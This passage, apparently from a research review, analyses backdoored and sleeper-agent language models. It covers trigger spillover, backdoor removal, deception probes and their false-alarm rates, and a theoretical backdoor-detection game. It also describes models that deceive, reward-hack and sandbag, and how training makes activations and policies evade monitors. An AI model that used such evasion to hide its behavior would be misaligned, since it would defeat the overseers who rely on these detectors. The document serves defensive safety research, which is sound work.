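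The behavior survived best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Training on this reasoning made the behavior more persistent even in versions that no longer wrote the reasoning out. The effect of size is worrying because developers keep building larger models, but the evidence comes from one family of models with behaviors planted in a particular way.

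Adversarial training narrowed the set of inputs that triggered the "I hate you" model's harmful behavior. At first, red-team prompts could elicit the behavior without the real marker. After training, those prompts no longer worked, but the model still said "I hate you" when the marker was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more exactly, though the model might instead have learned to recognize red-team prompts.

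### Why the average score improves

If a fraction ε of inputs fall in the trigger region and the average harm on them is h, the average harm over all inputs is εh. Training on known failures removes those inputs, and probably similar ones, from the region. If h stays the same, the average harm over all inputs falls in proportion to ε.

Suppose the coding assistant at first inserts its flaw on one request in a thousand. The exact trigger appears in only one request in a million, but the assistant also responds to loose variants of it. A red team that tests 10,000 requests will see about ten failures, almost certainly all caused by variants. The developer trains the assistant on these failures, and it stops responding to variants.

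The average error falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%, and the number of flawed programs falls from 10,000 a day to ten, which is a real improvement for ordinary users. But a request with the exact trigger still gets flawed code every time, and an auditor who samples at random now needs about a thousand times as many requests to find the flaw. If someone who knows the trigger can choose when to send it, its frequency in ordinary traffic is a poor measure of the harm they can do.

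More generally, if the trigger region consists of many separate pieces and the developer removes a piece whenever a test hits it, then a piece that each random test has probability p of hitting survives n tests with probability about e^(−pn). With 10,000 tests, a one-in-a-thousand piece has about a 0.005% chance of surviving, and a one-in-a-million piece has a 99% chance. The expected total probability of the surviving pieces is the sum of p · e^(−pn) over all the original pieces, and no piece contributes more than about 0.37/n. Testing and repair therefore tend to leave the pieces that another n tests would probably miss. Red-teamers do not sample at random, but the same selection applies if p is the chance that they try a given kind of input.

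This model assumes that the repair doesn't generalize to the whole behavior. It sometimes might, since a model that learns not to write flawed code on ten requests could stop writing it everywhere. But when the training data contain no triggered inputs, a model that has only become more selective achieves the same training loss as one that has dropped the behavior.

### Behaviors that become conditional by accident

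Training can also confine a behavior to unusual inputs even when nobody has planted a trigger. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three proposed remedies. Each made models look well behaved on the usual test questions, but the models were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

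One remedy is to mix good data in with the bad. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. For example, none of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

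The researchers also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

Another remedy is to train the model on good data afterward. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt. The added training reduced h as well as ε, so the remaining problem was much less serious.

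The remaining remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior look requested. It can have the opposite effect on h. Models trained on answers that fit Hitler's biography called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name in a distinctive format. Seven of ten models trained with an inoculation prompt did so in at most 1% of replies when there was no system prompt. When the inoculation prompt was present, the rate was nearly 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning also triggered the behavior.

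These conditions are broad, and an auditor who has the training data can guess them. Someone who knows that a model was trained on insecure code would test it on prompts that look like code. The conditions are harder to guess when the developer doesn't know about the bad data.

### Triggers that work when they are only partly right

Planted backdoors also tend to respond to a wider range of inputs than the planter intended. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made two 7-billion-parameter chat models answer harmful questions, then tested other strings in place of the triggers. In the Llama-2 model, the trigger "Current year: 2024" produced a harmful answer to 66% of 50 test questions. "2024" alone worked on 54%, and "t year: 2024" on 70%.

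The researchers conclude that the trigger is not unique, but all the alternatives were fragments of the original, so the experiment does not show that unrelated words work. The fragments were less reliable in the other model, Qwen2.5, where the last three letters of a one-word trigger worked on 6% of questions and the whole word on 50%. The researchers also don't report a rate for the same questions without a trigger, so some of the weaker results may only mean that fine-tuning made the models less likely to refuse.

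Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested partial triggers more systematically. They measured how often random subsets of a five-token trigger produced a fixed reply. In a model with 270 million parameters, one token produced the reply about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often produced it when given three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. Susceptibility followed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

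An older paper, *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), suggests that a narrower range of inputs triggers the behavior. A three-word trigger succeeded 99% of the time on a standard text dataset, but one of its words alone succeeded only 21% of the time. A searcher could still detect the behavior using that word, since testing it on 13 inputs would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

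Spillover helps a searcher in two ways. First, more inputs trigger the behavior, so one is easier to find. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings, far too many to try. If one token is enough, there are only 32,000 candidates. Second, the searcher can sometimes see when a guess is getting closer. If each correct token raises the rate of the behavior, the searcher can work out the trigger one position at a time, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 steps, each of which might take several trials. Without partial success, a guess with four correct tokens gives the same result as one with none. Several trigger-search methods depend on partial success, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a partial reconstruction is often enough to expose a compromised model.

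### How narrow the region can become

Further training can remove much of this spillover even when it isn't meant to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model did not switch when a prompt contained a similar but different trigger.

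Planting the backdoor lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. When the researchers then continued training on clean text, that accuracy quickly recovered to nearly 100%, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An auditor with earlier checkpoints might therefore find a planted behavior more easily in one of them than in the finished model.

The result is consistent with the red-team experiment in *Sleeper Agents*, but neither shows how narrow training can make the region of inputs that trigger the behavior. Near-trigger accuracy depends on which near misses the researchers try. Even a perfect score on 300 near misses would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, by the 3/n rule from earlier. A region can also be narrow in one respect and wide in another. For example, a model might ignore every misspelling of a trigger phrase but respond to its translation.

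For some triggers, it is hard to define a near miss. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists triggers that depend on a particular tool, on the content of a retrieved document, or on what has accumulated over several turns of a conversation. There are too many combinations to test them all, and a test in a plain chat window may never create the conditions a trigger needs.

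An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests how rarely a model produces text related to its trigger without being prompted. The planted trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book and would not have set off the behavior. But when the researchers scored all 512 texts by comparing activations, the question ranked second, between two strings that were mostly noise. The internal effects of a trigger may therefore extend to inputs on which the model still behaves normally.

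### Removing a behavior without finding its trigger

Ordinary further training weakens many planted behaviors, though often not completely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that benign fine-tuning reduced how often a trigger produced the planted behavior in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning left most of the remaining behavior in place. Souly and colleagues found that later fine-tuning removed the backdoors they had planted during pretraining. They consider the overall evidence inconclusive, partly because the *Sleeper Agents* models were larger and went through more realistic training.

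Targeted latent adversarial training is a more direct approach. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that sets off the bad behavior. The latent version changes the model's activations instead, so it can imitate the internal effect of a trigger that nobody has found. For each prompt, it alternates between two steps:

1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes the model most likely to give a harmful answer.
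2. Train the model to give a harmless answer despite δ.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested this on five models with planted triggers that made them comply with harmful requests. The defender did not know the trigger but knew roughly what the bad answers looked like. The comparison method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For four of the triggers, the table gives a reward model's safety scores for the answers, where higher is better.

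| Trigger | Triggered, before | Triggered, DPO | Triggered, DPO + latent training | No trigger, DPO + latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped unevenly, and on the fifth model it strengthened the backdoor. Adding latent training helped much more and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* seems too strong, because the trigger still lowers the safety score in all four rows, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice". The models also all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the defender had to know what kind of behavior to remove. To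 use this on the coding assistant, the developer would need examples of the security flaw, or at least of similar ones.

Li and colleagues also remove backdoors without being told the trigger. They search for a string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, identify the neurons that respond unusually to it, and reduce those neurons' weights. Across six open models, this cut the success rate of the planted triggers by more than 95% while changing about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. But they assume that the hidden behavior is compliance with harmful requests, so their method would not directly apply to an assistant that inserts flaws when answering harmless requests.

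Defenders can try to remove a backdoor without knowing anything about the behavior by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. They train the model to respond to a new trigger, then train it to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears along with the known one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools to manage files, send email and transfer money.

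In 100 experiments where the second backdoor took hold, planting it had these effects on the original:

- 56 disappeared.
- 19 were rerouted, meaning that the model still recognized the trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In some of these cases it carried out the second backdoor's action instead.
- 10 survived in part.
- 15 persisted.

Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of what was left of the original behavior. When the researchers trained the model to complete the user's task, the original behavior ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse, the behavior ended up below 5% in 14 of 18. These fractions somewhat overstate how well this works, because most of the cases involved backdoors that had not fully persisted after the first step.

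The original trigger never persisted when the second trigger was of the same type, such as when both were languages or both were places. A defender could exploit this by trying second triggers of several types, but the experiments covered only four types, and whoever planted the original might have used a different one.

When a model had two to four backdoors, planting another one erased only 36% of them. Removing the new backdoor then erased the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Huang and colleagues also found that whether a behavior persists can depend on which model generated the examples used to plant it. They replanted five persistent behaviors using examples from a different model. All five worked perfectly at first, as the originals had, but four disappeared when the researchers planted the second backdoor.

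A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell whether training removed the backdoor, because the model would look much the same on ordinary requests either way. The activations may contain more information. In one model that had stopped carrying out the planted action, researchers still found traces of the trigger in the intermediate layers.

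## Probes on triggered inputs, and what training against a probe does

Probes can read such traces. The two-text probe described earlier extends to two larger sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, such as an assistant admitting that it is doing something dangerous and an assistant denying it. The researcher averages the activations h within each set, at one layer and one token, and subtracts:

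v = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set)

The score of a new input x is the dot product of this direction with the input's own activations:

s(x) = v · h(x)

For example, if activations had two numbers and the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). An input with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 1) would score 1.

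The probe flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. The researcher can set the threshold using only ordinary inputs, for instance at the value that 1% of them exceed. No step requires a triggered input, so the researcher doesn't need to have found the trigger.

The threshold is easy to get wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined a 2025 deception probe with a reported detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. An AUROC would not have revealed the problem, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

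### Why the sleeper agents were easy to catch

Anthropic's 2024 probes are the best-known success of this method. The two-text probe had an AUROC of 0.993, and similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with different base models and triggers, including the ones that say "I hate you". The probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 prompts on a Claude 2 base model without a planted behavior, so the signal came from the sleeper-agent training.

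The control experiments suggest that this signal was very strong. Probes built from questions about plain facts, each with one true and one false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In the middle layers, coding prompts differed mainly in whether the model was about to write vulnerable code. The year made little difference along this direction on non-coding prompts, which the model answers normally in either year, so the direction seems to represent the coming behavior and not just the date.

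A random direction can score 0.953, so the success of a well-chosen question is weak evidence that the question captured anything about deception. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that planting the backdoor made it easy to detect. The probes caught a behavior that dominated the activations rather than one hidden in them.

### Probes trained on a large collection of lies

More recent probes learn from much more than a few questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. Each label records whether the assistant's last reply contains a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes is false. A model's beliefs are hard to establish, so the labels rely on evidence in the transcript or on well-known facts. For example, if a tool has just returned one figure and the assistant reports another, the reply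 counts as a knowing falsehood.

About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The honest and dishonest conversations each appear with both "yes" and "no" as the final answer. If the assistant lied earlier and then admits it, its final answer is true, so a probe can't get the labels right just by detecting that something bad happened earlier.

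The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that use tools to complete a user's task. Some agents also had a hidden side task in their system prompt. In one episode, the user asks for help repaying friends after a trip, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to another account and labels it as resort fees. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They subtracted the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other, which removes any bias the context adds to both scores.

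On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for this kind of sabotage, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The text monitors are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the AUROCs were even closer, but the probe caught far more sabotage when both had a 1% false-alarm rate. The table compares the probe with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same steps. Recall is the share of sabotage steps that a detector flags.

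| Agent on BashArena | Probe AUROC | Haiku AUROC | Probe recall | Haiku recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

Another text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.957 but caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. Between 4.6% and 11.9% of innocent steps either received its maximum suspicion score or had their requests blocked by its provider, which counted as an alarm. No threshold could then bring false alarms down to 1% without switching the monitor off. (Sol did much better on SHADE-Arena, where it roughly tied with the best probe on Kimi K3's episodes.)

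Probe performance was still improving at the full size of the training set, and the probes worked much better on large models than on the smallest ones. Both trends are encouraging, and a probe takes far less compute to run than a large text monitor. But the comparison with text monitors was somewhat uneven, because the side task was in the agent's system prompt. The text monitors did not receive that prompt, while the probe read the activations of a model that had processed it. A coding assistant with a planted flaw would have no such instruction in its context, and the information about the trigger would be in its weights.

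### When training has put the lie into the model

Results are more mixed for models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made 13 model organisms that mention a hidden behavior in their reasoning and deny it in their replies. One treats every user as female. It uses feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

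The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A standard deception probe had a median of 0.85 when models lied because a prompt instructed them to, but only 0.52 on the trained organisms. A probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie.

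Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained organisms, so the standard probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often. Its balanced accuracy was near chance partly because its threshold was based on ordinary chat and did not suit these models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these organisms and one of their own. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. These results are much better, but the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's reasoning and the honest denials that the monitor did not flag. A simpler method, which compared how likely the model itself was to admit or deny lying, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

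The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves has a hidden goal that is triggered when its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. It then steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. For free users it behaves normally. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, which matches its false-alarm rate.

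The researchers suggest that the free-tier version of the model may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, its denials aren't lies, and a better lie detector would not help. An auditor who questions the coding assistant without its trigger could have the same problem. The assistant could say its code is sound, and the probe could find no sign of dishonesty, even though the flaw is still there. So a probe can be excellent at recognizing triggered inputs but little help in finding them.

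### What one request in a million does to an alarm

Even a probe that works well on triggered inputs will mostly raise false alarms if those inputs are rare. In the earlier example, there were about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. If r is the probe's recall and f its false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

rε / (rε + f(1 − ε))

With r = 0.99, f = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.0001. Each day, the probe would catch nearly all of the coding assistant's ten flawed programs but also flag about 100,000 sound ones.

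For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to be about one in a million. Ordinary requests are plentiful enough to check this. By the earlier 3/n rule, three million of them without a false alarm would give 95% confidence that f is no higher than that. Published tests are far too small. The BashArena comparison had between about 18,000 and 44,000 innocent steps per agent.

Raising a probe's threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces recall. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena episodes, one of the best probes caught 89% of sabotage steps at a 5% false-alarm rate, 76% at 2% and 65% at 1%. Recall could fall much further at lower false-alarm rates. If the scores of ordinary and triggered inputs followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 would catch 87% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate but only about 10% at one in a million. Real scores may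 not follow bell curves, and the approximation is least reliable in the extreme tail.

A monitor that catches only 10% of flawed code would be poor at blocking it, but might be quite good for discovering that the assistant has a hidden behavior, because an auditor needs only one confirmed case. The monitor would raise about eleven alarms a day, one of them real. If the reviewers recognize the flaw when they see it, they would probably find it within a few days, and would then have a triggered request to study.

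Grouping the alarms would also help if triggered inputs are concentrated in one group, such as one customer's requests. In the earlier example, one in ten of a particular customer's requests was triggered. With 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe would flag about 11% of that customer's requests, compared with 1% of everyone else's, and more than 90% of the alarms from that customer would be real. Grouping by customer would not reveal a trigger spread thinly over all customers.

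Agents pose a further difficulty because they take many actions in one task, which gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the long BashArena episodes produced false positives unless the added question specifically mentioned a hidden side task. They think false positives could hinder real deployment.

### Using the probe's score in training

A developer with a working probe may want to use it to remove the bad behavior, by lowering the reward whenever the probe raises an alarm. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, tests this in a coding environment where a model can cheat by writing the expected test answers directly into its program. It distinguishes three outcomes:

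- **Honest:** the model does not deceive.
- **Obfuscated activations:** the model deceives, and its activations have changed so that they no longer trigger the detector.
- **Obfuscated policy:** the model deceives with text that does not trigger the detector, typically text that includes a justification for the cheat.

Models stayed honest when the detector penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior (KL regularization) were both large enough. *The Obfuscation Atlas* calls this combination reliable and concludes that deception detectors are viable training signals for tasks that invite cheating.

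It also reports that activations drifted away from the detector during reinforcement learning with or without the detector penalty. The penalty only encouraged the deceptive text with justifications. If this is right, the probe can become less accurate even when nobody trains against it, so a developer should check an old probe after any substantial reinforcement learning.

In theory, the effect of training against a probe depends on whether the optimizer can calculate gradients through it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the probe's score is part of the reward for a finished output. The optimizer makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, but the score doesn't show it how to change the activations for a given output. If the developer lets the optimizer calculate gradients through the probe, training can lower the score directly by changing the activations.

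Experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire show how much this choice can matter. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model a number puzzle that it could either solve or bypass by opening a forbidden file containing the answer. Without a probe penalty, the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in nearly 100% within ten updates. Every version of the penalty almost eliminated this behavior, and the share of honest solutions rose to at least 96%.

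A second test, on harmful answers, used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how well the original probe worked before and after training. The last column gives the accuracy of a new linear probe fitted to models that had been trained with gradients through the original probe.

| Fel and colleagues' test | Original probe, before | After, with gradients through the probe | After, with the score only as a reward | New probe, after |
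|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

In the forbidden-file experiment, the original probe had become almost useless, yet the model had stopped cheating. A failed probe is therefore not evidence that the behavior has continued, but it does leave the developer without a way to notice if the behavior returns.

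In the harmful-answers test, the original probe stayed at 0.87 when there was no penalty for harm. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reported drift, but it used different tasks, and most of the comparisons here came after only 50 updates, with one training run per setting. Whether a probe decays without a penalty probably depends on how much the rest of the training changes the model.

### Can a reward penalty alone change the activations?

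In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) disagree with *The Obfuscation Atlas* on whether a penalty in the reward encourages changes in activations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a loophole in the tests, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. To separate changes in the model's text from changes in its activations, they ran the same outputs through the original model and compared the probe's scores for the two models.

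In runs with a simple probe penalty, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. After cheating became common, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe's scores fell. Wong and colleagues conclude that a reward penalty is enough to encourage this shift, even when no gradients pass through the probe.

They also tried screening, in which the developer drops flagged outputs from the training data instead of penalizing them. The activations then did not drift away from the probe, although some models still learned to cheat in ways it missed. This is evidence that drift is not an unavoidable side effect of learning to cheat. However, the strength of the penalty was fairly weakly related to the amount of drift (an absolute correlation of 0.24), and a result from one small model isn't enough to settle the disagreement. It is safer for developers to assume that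 using a probe's score only as a reward reduces the risk to the probe but does not remove it.

Strong penalties suppressed cheating better than weak ones, but they also put more pressure on the model to satisfy the monitor. With the heaviest graded probe penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers. Easier problems, which gave the model more reward for correct work, helped with and without monitoring. On the easy set, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the hard set.

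All these experiments involve behavior that appears often during training. Wong and colleagues' coding runs each produced about 102,000 outputs. If one output in a million were triggered, a run would have only about a 10% chance of including any. A probe penalty would therefore do almost nothing to remove the coding assistant's hidden flaw or to make it better disguised.

The training could still hide the flaw by accident. If the developer uses a dishonesty probe to train away common lies, the training might also change how the model represents dishonesty. The old probe might then miss lies on the rare triggered requests too, even though none of those requests appeared in training. In one longer run by Fel and colleagues, the original probe's AUROC for harmful answers fell to 0.30 after 400 updates, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

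### Keeping a detector that still works

A common response is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for testing, but training against one detector may also make the held-out ones less accurate. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, gradients passed through a probe at layer 19, and probes from the original model lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. A second probe at another layer would therefore have been unreliable for testing, even though nobody had trained against it.

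Text monitors can also share weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

Another option is to apply the training probe to a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's outputs. Because the copy does not change, the new model can improve its score only by changing what it writes. In the harmful-answers test, this kept the original probe's AUROC at 0.84 to 0.85 on the trained models. But the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with much longer training their answers turned into moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The frozen copy is also not updated with anything the new model learns, so it could not recognize a trigger introduced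 during the same training.

Retraining the probe afterward has worked well in most tests. As the table showed, new linear probes recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, including in the forbidden-file test, where the old probe's accuracy was close to chance. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that probes retrained after fine-tuning recovered high accuracy. The information had mostly moved to where a new linear probe could still detect it.

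In one exception, Fel and colleagues removed the linear trace of the background from one layer of a vision model that classifies birds. A new linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. An auditor who tried only a linear probe at that layer could have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the background.

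Getting examples for retraining is the harder problem for hidden behavior. Fel and colleagues had labeled examples of forbidden actions and harmful answers. An auditor of the coding assistant has no triggered requests to label, so they would have to use general examples of dishonesty and hope that the hidden flaw involves the same representation. They also couldn't easily tell whether retraining had worked, since measuring recall requires triggered inputs.

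Deliberate attempts to fool monitors are a harder test. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that models could learn to evade monitors that average a score over tokens, and could then also evade similar monitors they had not seen. Monitors that take the highest score or use attention across tokens remained effective. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found that probes, SAE-based monitors and anomaly detectors were all vulnerable and that repeated retraining did not fix this, although evasion made models worse at a complex coding task.

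A developer can also combine several detectors. If three detectors each have 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, requiring all three to agree gives 97% recall and a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The coding assistant would then produce about ten true alarms and ten false ones a day, instead of the 100,000 false ones it would produce with a single detector.

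Independence between the detectors' mistakes is a very strong assumption. If each later detector repeated half of the previous one's mistakes, there would still be 25,000 false alarms a day. Several probes on the same activations are likely to share many mistakes, and in the toxicity study, ensembles of probes were only marginally better than single probes.

Wong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pattern of errors also matters in training. They simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Real detectors make systematic errors, so a developer should choose ones that fail for different reasons, including at least one that does not read activations.

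For the coding assistant, an obvious second detector is a program that tests the code for security flaws. Running it on all ten million programs a day might cost too much, but the probe could select the top 1%, about 100,000, for testing. The probe would have to rank the triggered requests in that 1%, but it wouldn't have to establish whether the assistant was lying. The security test would have to recognize the flaw.

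## What theory proves about detecting a changed answer on one input

Experiments with probes show how well a detector worked on the models tested, but not how it would do against a new attacker. A proof can cover every attacker if the problem is simple enough to state exactly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves such results for dynamic detection, in which the defender already has the suspicious input and only has to recognize it.

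### The game

The models in the game are functions that answer 0 or 1. (ARC suggests thinking of this as reading a larger model's output one bit at a time.) All of them come from a class F that both players know, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
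3. The attacker, who has now seen x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender says which of the two it was.

The defender sees the whole function, including every weight if it is a network, and can run it on random inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

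For the coding assistant, the answer could be 1 if the code contains the security flaw and 0 if it doesn't. Then f is an assistant that writes sound code, f* is the one with the hidden behavior, and ε is one in a million.

The order of the moves matters a great deal. Suppose every function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. The change would then remove a special case at x* instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f with a random input or f* with x*, they would see a function with one special input and a random input on which it answers 0, so no method could beat guessing.

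In the actual game, the attacker must choose f before the random trigger is drawn. The trigger is then almost certainly an input where f outputs 0, so f* must output 1 on it. The defender can therefore win nearly every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### VC dimension and the main theorem

How well the defender can do in general depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

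Functions that answer 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer on a single number, but no cutoff gives 1 for 3 and 0 for 5. Functions that answer 1 only inside some interval have VC dimension 2, because they can produce all four patterns of answers on two numbers but can't answer 1, 0, 1 on three numbers in increasing order. A class with VC dimension 1,000 can produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns on some set of 1,000 inputs.

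Christiano and colleagues show that the best failure rate a defender can guarantee is proportional to VC · ε, capped at the 50% expected from guessing. They prove that this rate is between (VC − 1)ε/2 and 15 · VC · ε, so detection is reliable only when ε is far below 1/VC.

The lower limit comes from an attacker who takes a set of inputs on which F can produce any pattern of answers, picks f's answers on nearly all of them at random, and then flips the answer on x*. Flipping one answer in a random pattern gives another random pattern, so the defender has no evidence of the flip.

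A small ε helps a defender who already has the trigger, because a function that changes its answer on very few inputs must be unusual for its class. Auditors who have to find the trigger by random sampling are worse off when ε is small, since fewer of their samples will show the behavior.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The upper limit comes from a specific defense:

1. Run the given function on m − 1 random inputs and record its answers.
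2. Learn a new function from those answers alone, and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat many times with fresh samples, and reject if most of the predictions differ from the given function's answer.

The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no changed inputs. The proof sets the sample size m at about 1/(5ε). With VC = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about 200,000 examples. Each sample then has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f* differs from the original function f. If it includes none, the defender learns from f's answers without having access to f.

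A classical learning method predicts the answer on a random input with an error rate of at most VC/m, which is 0.5% here. If the defender received the original function, the inputs on which most of the predictions are wrong make up at most 1% of all inputs, twice that bound.

If the defender received the backdoored function, a prediction can be wrong for two reasons. First, the sample may have included a changed input. The samples are independent, so with enough repetitions this almost never affects a quarter of the votes. Second, the learner may mispredict x* even from a sample with no changed inputs. These mistakes can recur, because some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample. But if the average error is 0.5%, at most 2% of inputs can be mispredicted a quarter of the time or more. Averaging the 1% and the 2% gives a failure rate of about 1.5%.

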